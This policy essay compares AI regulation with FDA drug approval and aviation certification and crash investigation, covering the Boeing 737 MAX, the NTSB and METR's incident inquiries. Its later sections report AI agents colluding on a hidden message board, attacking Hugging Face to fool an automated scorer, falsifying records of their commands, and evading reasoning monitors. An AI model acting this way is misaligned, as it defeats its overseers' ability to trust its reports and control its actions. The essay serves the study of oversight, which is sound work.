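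Even a trial with 3,000 volunteers is too small to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, and can change the drug's warnings or withdraw it. It can also require further studies, but companies often don't finish them. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. An AI regulator that approved a model on the promise of later tests could have the same problem.

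### The company runs the tests and the agency judges them

Drug companies, not the FDA, pay for and run most drug trials, often through contractors, so an "FDA for AI" would not have to test every model itself. Anthropic also used contractors for its bioweapon trial, but a drug company has to satisfy the FDA about the design of its trials and then accept the agency's decision.

Carpenter and Ezell call this "approval regulation", which combines compulsory testing with a veto. Because the agency can refuse approval, companies have a reason to run the tests the way it wants, and it can base its decision on the results. A drug company also wants approval for its future products, so it has a reason to keep the reviewers' trust. METR, by contrast, needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access.

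The company also bears the burden of proof, so an inconclusive result keeps the drug off the market. With AI, an inconclusive result usually doesn't stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though one biology test was inconclusive about whether the model could match the experts. A regulator with the FDA's powers could have told OpenAI to repeat the test with a helpful-only model before selling Astra.

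### Trade secrets and user fees

Companies must give the FDA required data even if it is commercially valuable. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets, and the agency removes them from the reviews it publishes after approving a new drug. But at an April meeting held by the FDA (2026), consumer groups raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

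An AI regulator could adopt the same rule. Such a rule would have let a regulator see the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. But a leak would do more damage in AI than in medicine. A patent usually protects a drug's formula even after rivals have read it, while AI developers protect many of their training methods only by keeping them secret.

Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's work. The agency's *Financial Report to Congress* for 2025 shows that it spent $1.36 billion of industry fees and $399 million of public money on reviewing drugs, so fees covered 77% of the cost. Fees provide about half of the agency's total budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

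A company can't easily use these fees to buy an approval. It pays an application fee, about $4.6 million for the 2027 financial year, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fees go into a common pool, and a formula in law sets the total the FDA aims to collect, so one more approval doesn't increase the agency's income.

The industry as a whole has more influence. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade body, notes that the FDA's power to collect them will otherwise lapse on 30 September 2027. BIO describes itself as a lead industry negotiator of the next agreement, which sets targets for how quickly the FDA reviews drugs. The companies therefore help write the terms on which the agency works, and the agency has a strong reason to reach a deal with them.

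Fees from AI developers would need similar protections, but these might work less well. Many drug companies share the FDA's costs, while half a dozen frontier developers might pay most of an AI regulator's budget. If one of them stopped building frontier models, the regulator could lose much of its income.

Public funding wouldn't remove political influence either. In the same week that Prasad and Makary announced the one-trial standard, the FDA reversed its refusal to review a Moderna flu vaccine, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports. Political appointees could change an AI regulator's standards just as quickly.

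### Proposals for an AI equivalent

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the government was studying a process to release models only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed in June was voluntary and much less demanding. It allowed up to 30 days for government review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks stressed that the order forbids a new licensing system.

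The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in October that AI companies should have to prove to a regulator that their products are safe before release, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He also said that satisfying the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. A 2025 bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release.

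Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, presumes the opposite. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critics objected that this lets companies dictate how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The burden of proof may matter more than the threshold. If nobody can tell whether a model crosses the threshold, Hinton's rule would keep it off the market, while a rule like Anthropic's would presumably let the company sell it.

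The case for requiring approval of frontier models rests on several claims. The models can cause harm as serious as a bad drug's, and testing can reveal some of the danger before release. The developer should supply the proof because it has the best information and earns the profit. A regulator can judge that proof and enforce its decision. Preventing the harm is worth the delay.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supports the claim about severity in *Safe before sale* (2023). The paper drew on interviews with 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. It recommends requiring approval before sale, with compulsory outside audits. The claim about who should supply the proof is also convincing, since outsiders can't easily find out what the developer already knows. It is harder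 to defend the claims that a regulator could judge the proof, that it could enforce a refusal, and that the delay would be worthwhile.

### What would the regulator approve?

A drug application names a use and a group of patients. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on the trial's endpoints, the outcomes it will measure, such as survival or tumour growth. A frontier model has no defined use of this kind. Carpenter and Ezell count the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk among the greatest obstacles to approval regulation. Drug reviewers know from decades of data to check for liver damage, but AI testers may not have thought of the most important harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

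*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks what "proven safe" could mean for a model. The FDA doesn't require proof that a drug can never cause harm. It approves cancer treatments that can kill if the likely benefit to patients is greater than the risk. It would be just as unreasonable to require proof that a model could never contribute to harm. An AI regulator could ask a narrower question that an uplift study can provide evidence on, such as whether a model with its safeguards on would meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon.

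The evidence would still be weaker than that from a good drug trial. Researchers can check whether shrinking tumours predict longer survival because they have records of many cancer patients, but nobody has records of enough AI-assisted attacks to check whether success in a simulated network predicts success in a real one. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside a trial.

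The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the FDA's approach best suits AI products with a specific use, and that it may be unworkable for general-purpose models. A regulator could judge a tool for reading X-rays more easily, but someone planning a biological attack would probably use a general-purpose model. Requiring approval only for specialised products would therefore miss the dangers that frontier evaluators look for.

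Models also change more often than drugs. A developer can retrain a model or give it new tools, and the regulator would have to decide when the changes made it a new product. The FDA already faces this problem with medical software. It can agree on a plan with the manufacturer that allows specified changes without a new approval, though a new use still needs one. A similar plan for a frontier model could allow routine fixes but require new tests if its scores on biology tests rose by a set amount.

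### Harm to people who don't use the product

The people who take a drug get most of its benefits and bear most of its risks, so the FDA can weigh the two for the same group of patients. A model can benefit its users while harming other people, which strengthens the case for government review but also makes the risk harder to measure, because nobody could ethically give a model to randomly chosen attackers and measure the harm.

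Some drugs also harm people who don't take them. Overuse of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, and some patients resell their opioids. Approval alone doesn't control these risks, so doctors and pharmacists decide who can have the drugs. Anthropic similarly has separate access rules for Fable and Mythos. A regulator could approve a model for hospitals or security firms but not for the general public.

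Drug approval may still be the wrong precedent for the worst dangers from AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels based on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Those rules exist largely to protect people outside the organizations that handle them.

### A model waiting for approval

Carpenter and Ezell point out that unsuccessful drugs sit on a shelf, where they pose little risk. An approval gate just before public release would not work as well for frontier models, because it would come too late to prevent harm from theft or internal use.

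A partial solution could follow the FDA's own rules, which require a company to get permission before the first volunteer takes a drug, years before any sale. The AI equivalent would be requiring permission before a company uses a new model internally, especially if the model has access to the company's code and computers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill from December 2026, would require independent testing before dangerous systems are "used or deployed". The Ada Lovelace Institute would also require developers to notify regulators before large training runs.

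Such rules would be harder to enforce than drug rules. A drug company can't easily hide a trial involving dozens of hospitals and thousands of patients, but an AI developer could let its staff use a new model without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect large training runs from the computing power they need. This would show that a model probably existed, but not how staff were using it. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules, and its model could then help attackers anywhere.

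### The cost of waiting

PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Understanding US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Approval Processes* reports that a drug takes about 12 years on average to go from its first animal tests to approval. It also cites a 2020 study that put the median cost at $985 million, close to Hinton's figure. Most of those 12 years go to research and trials, and the FDA's review takes only 4% to 7% of them. Similarly, an AI regulator that decided within a month could still cause a long delay if it required evidence that took a year to produce.

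Suppose a new model would save 10,000 more lives a year than the models already on sale, through better diagnoses and faster medical research. Suppose also that the disaster people fear would kill a million. The table shows how much a review would have to reduce the chance of that disaster to prevent more deaths than the delay would cause.

| Delay | Lives lost by waiting | Reduction in risk needed |
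|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 820 | 0.08 percentage points |
| 90 days | About 2,500 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10 months | About 8,300 | 0.83 percentage points |

These figures are invented, and delaying a model that helped less with medicine would cause fewer deaths. But they show that a small reduction in risk is enough to justify a one-month delay, while a ten-month delay needs a reduction ten times as large. If the developer released an update every two months, a ten-month review of each one would be very hard to defend. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public can identify the victims of a bad approval more easily than the people a delayed product would have saved.

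Unclear standards make delays worse. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, complains that the White House has held back models when no one knows what would make them safe enough to release. A drug company can at least ask the FDA beforehand what evidence it wants. High costs would favour the largest developers, so the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users.

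More staff could shorten the wait. BIO credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", in which Americans got new medicines later than people in other countries. In 2025 the FDA had the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff working on drug review, at a cost of about $1.76 billion. CAISI's budget is less than 1% of that. If Congress gave CAISI a veto over frontier models without a much larger budget, developers could expect either long delays or superficial reviews.

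## How aircraft are certified and crashes investigated, and how far the comparison holds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. A separate agency with no regulatory role investigates crashes.

### Type certification and delegation

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, for example by calculation or flight test. The manufacturer produces this evidence, and the FAA or someone acting for it formally finds that the design complies. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals.

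Under aircraft certification rules, a system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Showing this through test flights alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to tests of AI models. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵).

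The FAA once relied mainly on individual engineers whom it appointed but manufacturers paid. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company choose and manage the staff who made findings for the FAA. Boeing's unit grew to about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

Delegation saves the government money. In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design best. An AI regulator would face the same pressures to delegate, probably more strongly, because few people outside the developers can test a frontier model. Stein and colleagues estimate that AI might need 600 to 900 public auditors, but they scaled that figure from aviation, where the agency already delegates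 much of its work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as an amendment to a design it had first approved in 1967. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

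On 29 October 2018, a false reading from that sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The first version could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. After a redesign in 2016, it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees using a reading from only one sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not.

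Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation" among the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would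 react within four seconds. The committee found that several of the employees representing the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

A House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical staff "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's report on the 737 MAX, and other reviewers judged the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers more favorably. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was appropriate and effective. Poor maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash. But Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had followed the rules, and the House committee concluded that the rules were flawed if a compliant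 aircraft could crash twice in five months.

### What the MAX shows about testers inside a company

Boeing employed its certification staff and controlled their careers. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the certification staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Donors pay METR's embedded AI evaluators, who should therefore be freer of that kind of pressure, but they lack the legal authority that Boeing's staff had.

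The simulator test is a warning for both arrangements because people with the right access saw the danger, but the information went no further. An embedded evaluator therefore needs a way to report a serious concern without asking the company first. This is hard when most of what the evaluator sees is confidential under contract.

A review can also become outdated. Boeing redesigned MCAS, so even a sound review of the early version could have revealed little about the aircraft it sold. AI developers also change models after outsiders have tested them, so an evaluator's agreement should require the developer to report any important change made before release. The evaluator can then decide whether the earlier conclusion still holds.

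### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but put more conditions on it. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and they can speak to the agency directly. The law forbids managers from interfering with their work. It also restricts delegation for new and critical features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

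The new rules did not quickly change how Boeing's staff felt about speaking up. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that the company's reporting arrangements still left room for retaliation. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing sign off individual MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume signing them off in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors signing them off in the other weeks. An AI regulator could copy this by testing some models itself and comparing its results with those of the company's testers.

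### Investigators who can't regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can only make recommendations and cannot ground an aircraft or fine a manufacturer. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, but may refuse them. Congress made the NTSB independent of the department in the 1970s because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault.

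The NTSB needs the manufacturer's knowledge as much as the FAA does, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to join an investigation as "parties". The parties supply technical staff and can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and courts can't admit the NTSB's reports as evidence in damages claims, so the parties have less reason to treat the investigation as a trial.

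A party to a crash investigation can lose its privileges if it breaks the rules. In June 2024, during the investigation of a door panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing gave journalists information the NTSB had not released. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative material but kept its own power to demand the company's records. In AI, by contrast, the company usually decides what the investigator may publish.

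Crashes are rare, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, six weeks after a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached pilots at TWA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began two years later. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation, though not for crimes or accidents.

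Even a good reporting scheme depends on what people think to write down. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that MCAS was using. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention switching off the motor, so the next crew did not learn that this had saved the earlier flight.

AI has no equivalent scheme covering the whole industry. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes aviation as a model and cites its system for classifying the human factors behind accidents. METR's study of four developers' internal models comes closest in practice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the study documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and sometimes tried to hide what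 they had done. But the study depended on companies volunteering the information. A confidential scheme could also take reports from employees, if it protected them from being fired for reporting.

### METR's proposal and its first two inquiries

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that outsiders investigate serious incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which models took part, what safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also ask why the incident happened, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedy would work.

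To answer them, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a quicker one first to establish basic facts.

OpenAI had already agreed to a much narrower outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This is a more general kind of cheating than stealing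 the answers to a test, which was the motive given in early accounts.

| | NTSB crash investigation | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven questions, with dates set by OpenAI |
| Evidence | Legal power to demand it | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share |
| Company's role | Supplies experts and proposes findings | Comments on the draft and can redact non-public information |
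| Time | Usually a year or more | Six days on site, with a report about six weeks after the attack |
| Afterwards | Formal recommendations, some of which require an answer | No required response |

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research member of the team, writes in a post that the agreement did not cover assessing OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat. METR got answers to many of its questions about what happened, but to few about why it happened.

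OpenAI was helpful within those limits. It invited the team back twice, supplied more data when METR said its material was incomplete, and let METR use about $400,000 worth of its models for free. But METR disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders again had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, since a manufacturer can't keep it out of a crash investigation.

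The agreement for METR's inquiry into four incidents at Anthropic looks broader. Anthropic promised to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its staff share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

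The inquiry was useful before it produced any findings. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed and used them to identify a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

Both inquiries depended on the company's consent. Two writers, Arnold and Llerena, have called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR, Common Dreams reports. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. A body with legal powers could supply those facts even when a company did not want to disclose them. It would also be more independent than an organisation investigating itself, as the UK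 institute did after its July incident (AISI, 2026).

### Failure rates that nobody knows

Aircraft engineers can calculate very small risks because they know how often parts fail and can often keep one failure from causing another. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model, and the model and its monitors may not fail independently.

Anthropic ran new monitors on the records of its incidents. Some that read the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Since the same bad reasoning accompanied the attack and made these monitors miss it, multiplying the model's rate of misbehaviour by the monitor's miss rate would badly understate the danger. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

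Aviation has the same problem where people are involved. Boeing's analysis treated the pilots as the backup if MCAS went wrong, but the faulty sensor also set off a confusing set of alarms, which made it harder for them to work out what was happening. The physics of flight was well understood, but the assumption about human behaviour was wrong. AI evaluators have to make far more assumptions of this kind, about attackers and users as well as models, so for now a numerical safety target like the FAA's would give AI regulators false precision.

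### Incidents that nobody notices

An AI incident can pass unnoticed, unlike an airliner crash. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. At least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. An investigator who waits to hear of an accident would miss such cases, so an AI scheme would have to require companies to search for them.

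The records may also be unreliable, because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, can falsify the record of what it did. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the Hugging Face incident, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. In October, METR urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

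Outsiders can watch the public internet for signs of misbehaving agents, though they may not learn who is running them. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report of agents searching historical newspapers, but the model and the operator are both unknown.

Investigators may also know that a model acted badly without knowing why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that they need to find the cause, because past inquiries into worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. In Anthropic's case, further work led to a less innocent explanation. In July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation, but it later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

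Investigators of AI incidents have a great advantage over crash investigators. They can rerun the same model from just before it went wrong and change one detail, while crash investigators can't repeat a flight with one gauge altered. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 this way, editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the target was real did not much change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

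### Investigations that outlast the product

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 and received its certificate in 2017. Airlines may fly an aircraft for decades, so a crash report that takes two years can still protect many passengers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months after METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, a two-year investigation of an AI incident would probably describe a model that few people still used.

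The NTSB partly solves this problem by publishing a preliminary report, usually within about 30 days. METR similarly proposes a quick inquiry followed by a deeper one. The deeper inquiry would be worth finishing even after the model was no longer in use if it found a fault in how the company trains models, since the next model may inherit it. The OpenAI inquiry did not look for such a fault. Anthropic's own search found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but found that more alignment training reduced it.

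A quick warning is less useful if nobody acts on it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency reminded pilots what to do and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.
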